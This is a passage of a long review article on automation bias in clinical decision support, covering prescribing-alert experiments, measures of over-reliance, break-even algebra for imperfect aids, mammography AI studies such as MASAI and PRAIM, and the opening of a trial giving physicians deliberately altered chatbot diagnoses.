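# Automation bias in clinical decision support, and decision aids that widen human judgement

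## What automation bias is and how it is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than the available evidence warrants. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it in medicine, where clinicians increasingly use clinical decision support, which is software that gives them information, warnings or recommendations about a particular patient. Examples include programs that check drug doses, systems that mark suspicious areas on scans, and chatbots that suggest diagnoses.

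Prescribing alerts are among the most common forms of clinical decision support. When a hospital doctor enters a medicine into an electronic prescribing system, the software checks it for problems such as an interaction with another drug. If it finds one, it displays a warning, and the doctor either removes the medicine or overrides the warning and gives a reason. These alerts can prevent harm, but they can also warn against a safe medicine or miss a dangerous one.

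Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues tested both failures in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), with 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree. The students worked through nine vignettes (written patient cases) on a simulated prescribing system. Every vignette listed one medicine that was never safe for that patient. The alerts were correct in three vignettes and absent in another three. In the remaining three, the system flagged a safe medicine instead of the dangerous one. The students could open a standard drug reference at any time, and the researchers had told them to double-check the alerts because these were occasionally incorrect.

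| Share of vignettes in which the student... | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| prescribed the dangerous medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| withheld the safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts prevented most of the dangerous prescriptions. Students did worse on both measures with wrong alerts than with no alerts. More than half of them rated their knowledge of medicines as only fair, so the percentages may not hold for senior doctors. The design is still strong, because each student worked under all three conditions and the drug reference contained what they needed to catch the errors.

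### Errors, reliance and complacency

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, as when a student withheld a safe medicine because of a false alert. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes the usual formal definition, which was written by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues and covers both errors. It describes people who use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that they rely on the machine's output as a mental shortcut instead of searching for themselves.

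Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. The table shows under-reliance too: in 8.3% of the vignettes with correct alerts, students overrode the warning and prescribed the dangerous medicine. It also happens in working hospitals. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites two deployments in which clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their first judgement, and patient outcomes did not change. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both errors. Nobody can do this perfectly without already knowing the answer, so in practice the term describes how well a person uses the available evidence to tell good advice from bad.

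Anchoring is the tendency to shift a judgement towards the first answer one sees. It can affect people who do not particularly trust computers, since even an irrelevant number shifts people's estimates towards it. A pathologist who sees a software estimate of 60% tumour cells may study the slide carefully and still give a figure closer to 60% than she would have given without the software.

Complacency differs from automation bias in that the operator stops checking because the system has worked so far. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that it arises when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. A nurse who no longer glances at a bedside monitor because the alarm has always sounded is complacent. A doctor who reads a computer's interpretation of a heart tracing, looks at the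 tracing and then adopts the computer's mistake shows automation bias despite adequate monitoring. Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, treats commission errors as the clearer sign of automation bias because an omission error could come from either complacency or automation bias.

The word "complacency" also suggests laziness, which the facts may not support. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that complacency often seems the natural explanation when the real cause is a complicated decision under uncertainty that depends on the case, the operator's skill and the design of the software.

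### From flight simulators to prescribing systems

The first controlled evidence came from flight simulator experiments in the 1990s, which Mosier worked on with another psychologist, Linda Skitka. In the best known of them, 80 student volunteers flew a basic simulator, half of them with an automated aid, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The aid monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions, and it was very reliable but not perfect. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) found in *Does automation bias decision-making?* that the students without the aid outperformed those with it.

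*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* compared performance on the same events with and without an aid, and found that people with the aid did modestly better on every event where it worked properly. The comparison also ruled out general slackness as an explanation for the omission errors, because people without an aid missed the same events less often.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found automation bias in professional pilots of modern computerised cockpits, whom they tested in scenarios with built-in automation failures. Instructions meant to make the pilots feel accountable had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who already felt accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation double-checked more and made fewer errors. However, the researchers found this only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may simply be the ones who report feeling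 accountable. Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming cues that had never appeared. *Check the box!*, a study of personnel selection, describes a simulation in which crews were as prone to the bias as people flying alone.

Medical researchers took up the question later. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, screened 13,821 papers from several fields and kept 74. Most of the research showed better overall performance with decision support, but also new errors that evaluators often failed to recognise. The figure that later work repeats most often comes from the review's pooled analysis of four medical studies. Clinicians who received wrong advice made the corresponding wrong decision in 231 of 427 cases, compared with 172 of 407 for clinicians without the advice. The pooled risk ratio was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44), which means that wrong advice raised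 the risk of a wrong decision by about a quarter.

The popular 26% figure rests on only four studies, all dating from between 1995 and 2009. Three concerned computer readings of electrocardiograms. The fourth compared nurses checking computer-generated drug orders with nurses checking handwritten ones, and such orders are not really advice in the ordinary sense. The direction of the effect is credible, but the 26% figure cannot be assumed to hold for a present-day AI system.

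*Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) examined when the bias appears. Most specialists in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) held that it occurs only when a person does several tasks at once. Lyell and Coiera reviewed 40 studies, only six of them from health care, and found it in single tasks as well. These were typically diagnostic tasks with high verification complexity, meaning that checking whether the automation was right took a lot of work.

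In the prescribing experiment, the system logged every time a student looked at the drug reference. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) reports that students who opened the reference spent 34% of their task time reading it when they had no alerts, 18% with correct alerts and 27% with wrong alerts. Students who did not open the entry for the falsely flagged medicine were more likely to withhold it. The drop in checking is an experimental result, since the researchers controlled the alerts. The evidence that less checking leads to more errors is weaker, because students who check more may also know more.

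Mental effort does not fully explain automation bias. In the prescribing experiment, neither longer vignettes nor interruptions changed the size of the bias, although Lyell and Coiera suggest that designers lighten cognitive load to reduce it. In another analysis of the same data, students who made omission errors had experienced lower load than those who did not. The students who made these errors may have found the work easy because they had left the checking to the software.

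### What recent reviews find

Two reviews from 2026 cover the newer AI systems. Jackson and colleagues found 45 studies, each with at least 30 health professionals, that tested what makes AI advice more or less useful. One of their most consistent findings was that wrong advice lowered performance, which occurred in nine of the ten studies they counted on this point. Prior attitudes were another consistent factor, and clinicians with more trust in AI accepted its recommendations more often.

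Of 13 studies that measured whether explaining the AI's output improved performance, five found that it did, six found no effect and two found harm. Nine studies found that experts and non-experts gained about equally from AI, six found larger gains for non-experts and two found larger gains for experts. Jackson and colleagues explain the varied results for expertise by distinguishing between accepting advice and benefiting from it. Experts tend to accept less advice, but whether that helps them depends on how well they perform compared with the AI, because a clinician who outperforms it has little to gain from its advice and one who does worse has a lot to gain. They therefore recommend that designers aim for "appropriate trust" rather than simply more trust.

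Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed a broader set of 140 studies, of which 121 (86%) reported favourable results. The reviewers warn against reading this figure as an estimate of effectiveness. A study could count as favourable because users worked faster or liked the system. Benefits were clearest where the AI handled a limited step, such as putting urgent cases first or highlighting part of an image, and the clinician kept the final judgement. Frequent false alarms and poor fit with the daily routine added work.

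Both reviews rest mainly on short experiments. Only two of the 45 studies Jackson and colleagues reviewed took place in real clinical settings, and only one followed clinicians over time. People usually adjust their trust as they see a system succeed and fail, so single-session experiments may overestimate the bias or miss complacency that takes months to develop.

### Measures and comparison groups

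The simplest measure of automation bias is the rate at which people follow wrong advice. This rate alone overstates the effect of the advice, because people make some of the same mistakes without it. In the pooled medical studies, 54% of decisions matched the wrong advice, but 42% of the clinicians who never saw that advice made the same error.

A second measure avoids this by having each clinician answer alone, see the advice and then answer again. A negative consultation is a case in which a correct first answer changes to a wrong one, and a positive consultation is the reverse. Goddard found four medical studies that reported the rate of negative consultations, which ranged from 6% to 11% of cases. In one of them, 12% of consultations were positive and 6% negative. In another, correct answers rose from 29% to 50% even though 7% of cases went from right to wrong.

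In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used this measure with 28 trained pathology experts. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue image patches, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate. Accuracy improved overall with the AI, and the rate of negative consultations was about 7%. Time pressure did not make negative consultations more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

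Such rates have two weaknesses. People who answer the same question twice sometimes change their minds without advice, and none of these studies had a group that repeated the task unaided. The rate also depends on how often the advice was wrong. Suppose an aid is wrong in 10% of cases and its users are right 75% of the time on their own. If the aid's errors fall evenly across cases, it can cause negative consultations in at most 7.5% of cases, even if users adopt every wrong answer. A rate of 7% could therefore mean that users adopted nearly all of an accurate aid's errors or a small share of an inaccurate aid's errors.

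The same data can show effects of different sizes depending on the comparison group. In the prescribing experiment, students with wrong alerts missed the dangerous medicine 29 percentage points more often than students with no alerts. The difference is almost 70 points when they are compared with students who had correct alerts, because it includes both the harm from wrong alerts and the loss of help from correct ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study that reported this second kind of difference for radiologists shown right and wrong AI ratings of mammograms. This comparison is useful to a hospital that already depends on a system and wants to know what happens when it fails. Someone deciding whether to introduce the system should look at the comparison with no advice. Comparing each reader's answer with their own earlier answer shows whose mind the advice changed.

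For numerical judgements, researchers use the weight of advice to measure anchoring. If *I* is the person's initial estimate, *A* the advice and *F* the final estimate, then

weight of advice = (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*).

A pathologist who starts at 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and ends at 50% has moved halfway towards the advice, so she has given it a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it outright. Rosbach and colleagues note that people on average move only about 30% of the way towards advice, while general practitioners assessing cancer risk with AI moved about 54% of the way. In their statistical model, the AI's estimate had almost as much influence as the expert's first estimate. Averaging two independent and equally good estimates is sensible, so a high weight is a bias only when the advice is not good enough to justify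 it.

Clinicians' confidence cannot replace any of these measures. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a chatbot. With the chatbot, they felt more confident and found the work easier, even in cases where their answer had gone from correct to incorrect.

### When an imperfect aid helps

An aid that sometimes misleads its users may still be worth having, and a little algebra shows when. Let *u* be the clinicians' accuracy without the aid, *r* their accuracy after right advice and *w* their accuracy after wrong advice. If the aid is right in a share *p* of cases, accuracy with the aid is

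*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *w*.

This exceeds *u* only if

*p* > (*u* − *w*) / (*r* − *w*).

If clinicians are right 75% of the time alone, 85% after right advice and 55% after wrong advice, the break-even point is (75 − 55) / (85 − 55) = 20/30, or about 67%. The aid must be right more often than this to improve their accuracy. An aid that is right in 60% of cases lowers their accuracy to 73%, while one that is right in 80% raises it to 79%.

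An aid can help without being more accurate than its users. One that is right 70% of the time raises these clinicians' accuracy from 75% to 76%. If an aid is much more accurate than its users, they may do better to accept all its advice. One that is right 90% of the time raises the clinicians' accuracy to 82%, eight points below what they would reach by always following it. This supports the objection that deferring to a more accurate system can be right. The objection is strong wherever clinicians cannot tell the aid's good advice from its bad, but selective use is better than blind acceptance when they can.

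The average hides differences between types of error, among other things. For the dangerous medicines in the prescribing experiment, the formula gives a break-even point of 41%, so even a mediocre alert system would reduce the number that students missed. For the safe medicines, the break-even point is 96%, because students seldom withheld these without a false alert, so the same system could well increase the number needlessly withheld. No formula can determine how many needlessly withheld medicines would be acceptable to prevent one poisoning.

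The average also doesn't show which cases go wrong. The formula assumes that clinicians working alone do equally well on the cases the aid gets right and the cases it gets wrong. The aid does more harm than the formula predicts if it fails mostly on patients whom clinicians would have diagnosed correctly, and less if it fails on cases that clinicians would also have got wrong. Results can improve overall while getting worse for patients with an unusual disease or for the most skilled readers.

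The value of *w* can also change. Goddard found several studies in which a highly but not perfectly reliable system made its users less watchful. If greater reliability lowers accuracy after wrong advice from 55% to 35%, the break-even point in the example rises from 67% to 80%. A better aid would still usually give better results, but the gain would be smaller than its designers expect.

### Aids that widen judgement and aids that replace it

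Accuracy figures don't measure how well a person understands the situation, which matters most when the software fails. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley called this understanding situation awareness and divided it into three levels: noticing the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and anticipating what comes next. For example, a nurse notices that a patient's pulse is up and his blood pressure is down. She understands that in someone with an infection this may be sepsis, a dangerous reaction of the whole body, and anticipates that his organs may fail within hours unless treatment starts. An alarm that reads "possible sepsis" can spare her the first two steps, but if she comes to rely on it, she may be slower to see the pattern when no alarm sounds. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* describes the extreme case, in which people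 lose track of what the automation is handling and are unprepared when they have to take over.

Decision aids differ in how much of the judgement they leave to the person. A widening aid adds evidence, alternatives or checks, but the person still forms the judgement. Examples include a chart of a patient's laboratory results over time and a list of conditions the doctor has not yet considered. A replacing aid supplies a conclusion for the person to accept or reject, as when software names a diagnosis or a flight computer shows a pilot a finished route. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls this pattern "transactional" and describes it as the conventional one.

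Some evidence suggests that the form of advice affects how much people rely on it. Goddard cites a study in which displays that showed a system's status caused less bias than displays that told the user what to do. Jackson and colleagues cite another in which clinicians agreed with AI more often when it gave instructions than when it presented information neutrally. But more agreement is good when the advice is right, and one study on each point does not prove that aids that widen judgement are better. Aids that replace judgement also save time, which may be the reason a hospital bought them. Strong and colleagues suggest that clinicians who shift from active interpretation to passive checking may lose skill, a risk that few studies have examined.

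An aid's design does not determine whether it widens judgement in use. A doctor may take the first item on a list of five diagnoses and ignore the rest. A prescribing alert may prompt one user to open the drug reference and another to stop thinking about the prescription. Researchers therefore have to observe how people use the aid. They can count the alternatives a person explores, especially those the aid never offered, and log the information the person consults, as the prescribing system did. They can also ask people for an independent answer before showing the advice, and see whether their conclusions still differ from the software's and from each other's.

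These counts should be paired with a measure of accuracy, because a long list of diagnoses may contain only bad guesses, and people can open a page without reading it carefully. In the prescribing experiment, some students opened the entry for the falsely flagged medicine, which contradicted the alert. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* found that 46% of them still withheld the medicine.

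## Mammograms: radiologists shown wrong AI ratings

A mammogram is an X-ray image of the breast. Screening programmes offer mammograms to women without symptoms and take two views of each breast. A specialist called a reader decides whether the four images call for further tests. In Germany, two radiologists read each examination independently, and if either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist before recalling the woman. Almost all the images are normal. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied 461,818 women in the German programme. Of every 1,000 women, the programme recalled about 42, took biopsies from about 10 and found breast cancer in about six.

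Sensitivity and specificity measure a reader's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the reader recalls, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the reader does not recall.

Radiologists usually record their assessment as a category in the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS). Categories 1 to 5 run from a normal image to a finding that is very probably cancer. The category helps doctors decide what to do next but is not a diagnosis, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* groups the categories by their consequences for care, with 1 and 2 as benign, 3 as a grey zone, and 4 and 5 as malignant.

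### Computer-aided detection

Software for reading mammograms predates current AI systems. The US Food and Drug Administration first approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography in 1998, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of US mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*. CAD marks areas that may be abnormal without classifying them, so its makers intended it to widen radiologists' judgement. The radiologist was meant to look at the films first, then check the marks and decide.

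A British trial asked 50 practitioners to read 180 cases with and without a computer-aided detection (CAD) program called R2 ImageChecker, and its marks had no significant effect on their sensitivity or specificity. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 of these readers another 60 cases, half of them cancers, because the trial had included few cancers that the software missed. The software had marked 10 of the 30 cancers correctly, marked 11 only in the wrong place, and left nine unmarked. The researchers did not tell the readers that the software would perform much worse on these cases than in the trial.

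The readers found only 52% of the cancers. To check whether the cases were too hard, the researchers showed them to 19 other readers, who found 68% without the software.

| Share of correct decisions | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers left unmarked | 21% | 46% |
| Normal cases with marks | 92% | 87% |
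| Normal cases without marks | 94% | 88% |

The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. The readers with CAD recalled fewer women in every row of the table, even when the software had marked the cancer correctly. Some of the difference may therefore come from those readers being stricter about whom they recalled, but this is unlikely to explain all of it, since the gap was 25 percentage points for unmarked cancers and nine for correctly marked ones. Experienced readers later judged that six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. Excluding those six, readers found 33% of the unmarked cancers with CAD and 54% without it.

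Alberdi and colleagues offer two explanations. Readers may have searched unmarked images less thoroughly, or they may have noticed something ambiguous and dismissed it because the software had not marked it. The second explanation fits the original trial, in which readers who had been unsure about a normal case were more likely to clear it when they had CAD. Readers who do this treat the absence of marks as evidence that the image is normal, so the aid replaces their judgement instead of widening it.

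This may have been a reasonable habit, because the software put about two marks on the average case, so an image with no marks was informative. Each set of 60 cases in the original trial contained only one or two unmarked cancers, compared with nine in the new set. Readers had little chance to notice the change. Of the 10 who returned a questionnaire, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before.

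Computer-aided detection (CAD) also gave disappointing results in ordinary screening. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* describes a US study in which radiologists' overall accuracy fell with CAD, and another, from 2011, in which CAD led to more recalls without raising sensitivity. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and Buist, 2015) covered more than 625,000 mammograms read by 271 radiologists. CAD did not improve any measure of accuracy, according to Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015).

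Although the software's average effect in the British trial was near zero, a further analysis found both gains and losses, depending on the reader's sensitivity and the difficulty of the case (AuntMinnieEurope, *CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers*).

### The experiment with wrong BI-RADS suggestions

CAD only marked places to look at. Newer systems can also suggest a rating, which is closer to a finished conclusion. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), tested what happens when that rating is wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

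The table gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly. The last two columns, calculated from these results, show the expected accuracy if the aid were right 70% or 95% of the time.

| Experience | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Aid right 70% of the time | Aid right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 radiologists) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 61.7% | 76.7% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64.4% | 78.5% |
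| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71.3% | 80.5% |

If the aid is right 70% of the time, the least experienced group's expected accuracy is 0.70 × 79.7 + 0.30 × 19.8 = 61.7%. The 70% column matches the main part of the experiment, where 28 of 40 suggestions were right. The gap between the least and the most experienced group shrinks from almost 10 percentage points at 70% to about four at 95%. A department with a good aid could therefore see little difference between its junior and senior readers until the aid failed.

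The 95% column is based on the assumption that radiologists would respond to a rare error as they did to a common one. They might do worse, because a system that is nearly always right gives them less reason to check, or better, if the occasional wrong suggestion stood out more.

Nobody in the experiment rated the mammograms without suggestions, so the drop of about 60 points in the least experienced group does not measure harm alone, and no break-even point can be calculated. An aid that is right 95% of the time would help the least experienced radiologists only if they scored below 76.7% on their own. If the aid were right 70% of the time, that threshold would fall to 61.7%.

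The radiologists also under-relied on the AI. Every group rated only about 80% of mammograms correctly after a right suggestion, so they rejected roughly one right suggestion in five. Copying an aid that was right 95% of the time would have beaten the expected accuracy of even the most experienced group by more than 14 points. This comparison supports the argument for deferring to a more accurate system, but it treats all errors alike. The scoring counted only exact category matches as correct, and confusing a 1 with a 2 matters less to the patient than confusing a 2 with a 4.

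The review *Augmentation or erosion?* treats this kind of evidence as a signal that needs further testing. A more recent experiment fills some of the gaps. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked 10 readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, to interpret 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI system. The system made the errors itself, although the researchers had selected cases to include many of them. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

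When the AI raised a false alarm by marking a normal case, however, specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. The system displays a suspicion score from 0 to 100 for each marked area, and a low score may have reassured readers about an area that had worried them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which the highest score was 35. Six of the 10 readers marked a suspicious area on it without AI, but only two did with AI.

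Cameras tracked the readers' eyes during both rounds. In cancers that the AI missed, readers fixed their gaze slightly less often with AI (0.44 fixations per second) than without it (0.47). So small a change seems unlikely to explain a 32-point fall in sensitivity, so readers may also have looked at some of these cancers and judged them harmless. The experiment had no group that read the cases twice without AI, which means some of the shift towards fewer recalls could come from reading the cases a second time.

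The same shift of attention can help when the AI is right. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI, and spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. Searching this way is efficient if the cancer is in one of those areas.

### Experience and time pressure

Experience seems to protect radiologists most against AI ratings that are too high. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the least experienced radiologists were significantly more likely than both other groups to follow such ratings. They averaged 4.0 on the researchers' measure of bias, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced group and 1.2 for the very experienced group.

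*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a similar pattern in brain scans, in a study that also included readings without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall. When the AI raised a false alarm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. It fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and did not change among very experienced ones. Most of these groups had only three readers, so one unusual reader could shift a group's result, but the direction of the effect matches the mammography experiment.

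The practising screening readers in the studies by Alberdi and by Taib did much worse on cancers that the software had missed. An expert can examine a false alarm and reject it, but when the software misses a cancer, there is no mark to direct the expert to it.

Less experienced readers may also gain the most from good advice. Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* describes a 2026 study in which AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists towards that of breast specialists.

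A reader who changes a rating after seeing the AI's may have reconsidered the image or deferred to the AI. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, some radiology residents (doctors in specialist training) said they revised their ratings because the AI had pointed out a finding they had overlooked, and about as many said they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason.

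The best evidence on time pressure comes from the experiment in which Rosbach and colleagues asked pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images. The percentage matters because a genetic test needs enough tumour DNA to work. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the threshold for one common method. For half of the images, the experts had only 10 seconds.

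The 7% rate of negative consultations means that the AI's advice overturned 38 correct judgements in 560. It also corrected 29 wrong ones. By this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good, even though it brought the experts' estimates closer to the true percentages on average. This can happen because improving an estimate from 60% to 50% doesn't change a decision with a 25% threshold, while a small shift from 27% to 24% can reverse it.

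The conditions with and without the countdown each had 19 negative consultations in 280 judgements. In those consultations, the experts' final estimates missed the true percentage by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 points without it. This difference is less certain than it looks, because each group had only 19 judgements and they varied widely. The result for all judgements together is firmer: the average weight experts gave to the AI rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure.

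Pathologists who were more experienced, or who had been more confident in their unaided estimates, relied on the AI less. Higher confidence while using the AI was associated with greater reliance on it. The researchers note that a countdown may not resemble the pressure of a real laboratory, which usually comes from a large number of cases.

### Results from screening programmes

The MASAI trial, conducted in actual screening in Sweden, provides the strongest evidence against a pessimistic interpretation of these experiments. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, the software's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read an examination, and the software highlighted suspicious findings for them.

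In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025), Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues report that AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group. The false-positive rate was almost the same in both groups. Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group than in the control group (61,248 compared with 109,692).

The final analysis counted interval cancers, because finding more cancers at screening does not prove that fewer go unnoticed. Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65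 to 1.18). The trial narrowly ruled out an increase of 20% or more, as it had set out to do, but it did not prove that AI reduces interval cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

The gain in sensitivity may partly reflect overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused illness. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. Adding the 338 and 262 cancers found at screening gives totals of about 420 and 355. Random assignment should have produced groups with similar numbers of cancers, so many of the extra cancers in the AI group would probably otherwise have appeared later. Others may have been overdiagnosed. Both kinds raise the measured sensitivity. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

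Germany's PRAIM study (Eisemann and colleagues) was larger but not randomised. Its 119 radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI. After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was slightly lower with AI, at 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3 without it.

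The researchers adjusted their analysis because some radiologists used the AI mainly for examinations it had already labelled normal and switched to other software for the rest, which left more cancers in the group without AI. Several checks gave similar results, but the evidence is still weaker than that from a randomised trial. At least one author is affiliated with Vara, the company that makes the software.

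In PRAIM, two radiologists read every examination, though they spent less time on those labelled normal. The study did not measure a reduction in workload, but the researchers calculated that workload would have fallen by 56.7% if nobody had read the examinations labelled normal, while the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. They have yet to report interval cancers, which need two to three years of follow-up.

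### How bias and benefit can coexist

AI errors were much more common in these experiments than they are in practice. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 30% of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, and in the eye-tracking study the AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, the older version of a current system gave its highest risk score to 87.1% of the cancers detected by screening, and the newer version to 93.5%.

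A modest improvement in finding the cancers that an AI system detects can outweigh a large bias on the few it misses. Suppose that the system misses 10 of every 100 cancers, and that readers become 32 percentage points less likely to find those 10, as in the eye-tracking study. Readers would then miss about three more cancers. If they also became four percentage points more likely to find the other 90, they would gain between three and four.

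Which cancers the AI misses also matters. Both versions of the system gave their highest score to only about 45% of interval cancers. But screening had, by definition, missed those cancers too, so a falsely reassuring score would often have made no difference.

PRAIM offers some evidence on the size of both effects. The software classified every examination, but only radiologists using the AI viewer saw the result. Among examinations labelled normal, screening found 20 cancers in 154,891 when at least one reader used the AI, and 25 in 107,164 when neither did. At the second rate, screening would have found about 36 cancers in the AI group. Some of the difference of 16 may reflect omission errors by readers who trusted the label. The numbers are small and unadjusted, and readers chose when to use the AI, so the difference could have other causes.

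PRAIM's software also had a "safety net", which warned readers when they had judged an examination normal but the AI had rated it highly suspicious. Readers saw 2,233 of these warnings and changed their minds after 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Even if all 16 missing cancers were due to automation bias, the safety net led to the diagnosis of more than 12 times as many.

The safety net may have limited over-reliance because readers gave their own verdict first and saw few warnings. The old CAD programs put about two marks on the average case, while the PRAIM software issued warnings on only 1.5% of examinations. Readers could take each warning seriously, and they still rejected more than half.

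AI can also improve screening without influencing the reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which radiologists read mammograms without seeing the AI's results. Every examination that the AI scored above a set threshold then went to group discussion, even if no radiologist had selected it. A higher detection rate therefore does not show that a programme's readers interpret images better.

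MASAI compared whole screening systems, so a reader who became less careful could go unnoticed if the software found enough additional cancers. Nobody knows how often its radiologists missed a cancer because of a low risk score, or whether junior readers did so more often than senior ones. The published results also do not show how well these radiologists would now read without AI. In PRAIM, the 1,156 warnings that radiologists rejected may have been false alarms or missed chances to find cancer early. Eisemann and colleagues plan to investigate them in the follow-up.

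## Chatbot diagnosis: whether training protects physicians from wrong advice

Mammography software rates an image or marks part of it. A chatbot built on a large language model (a program that generates text one likely word after another) can give a physician a complete diagnosis with reasons, and its wrong answers read as smoothly as its right ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* raised the concern that this fluency makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly. One proposed remedy is to teach physicians how language models work and how to check their answers.

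### The Lahore trial

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and his colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan. Their paper, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, appeared in the journal NEJM AI in 2026. Every physician had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

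The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. They could use conventional references and, if they wished, read recommendations from GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive the recommendations unchanged. For the other 22, they inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the vignettes.

The researchers intended the errors to be subtle but serious, and identifiable by trained doctors, according to MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's public record. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, describes one of them. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that grew worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease that disrupts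 the signals from nerves to muscles. The diagnosis in the altered recommendation was amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement. The recommendation cited an electromyogram, a recording of electrical activity in the muscles, that appeared nowhere in the case, so a physician who reread the vignette could have caught the mistake from either the antibodies or the missing test.

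| Average per vignette | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
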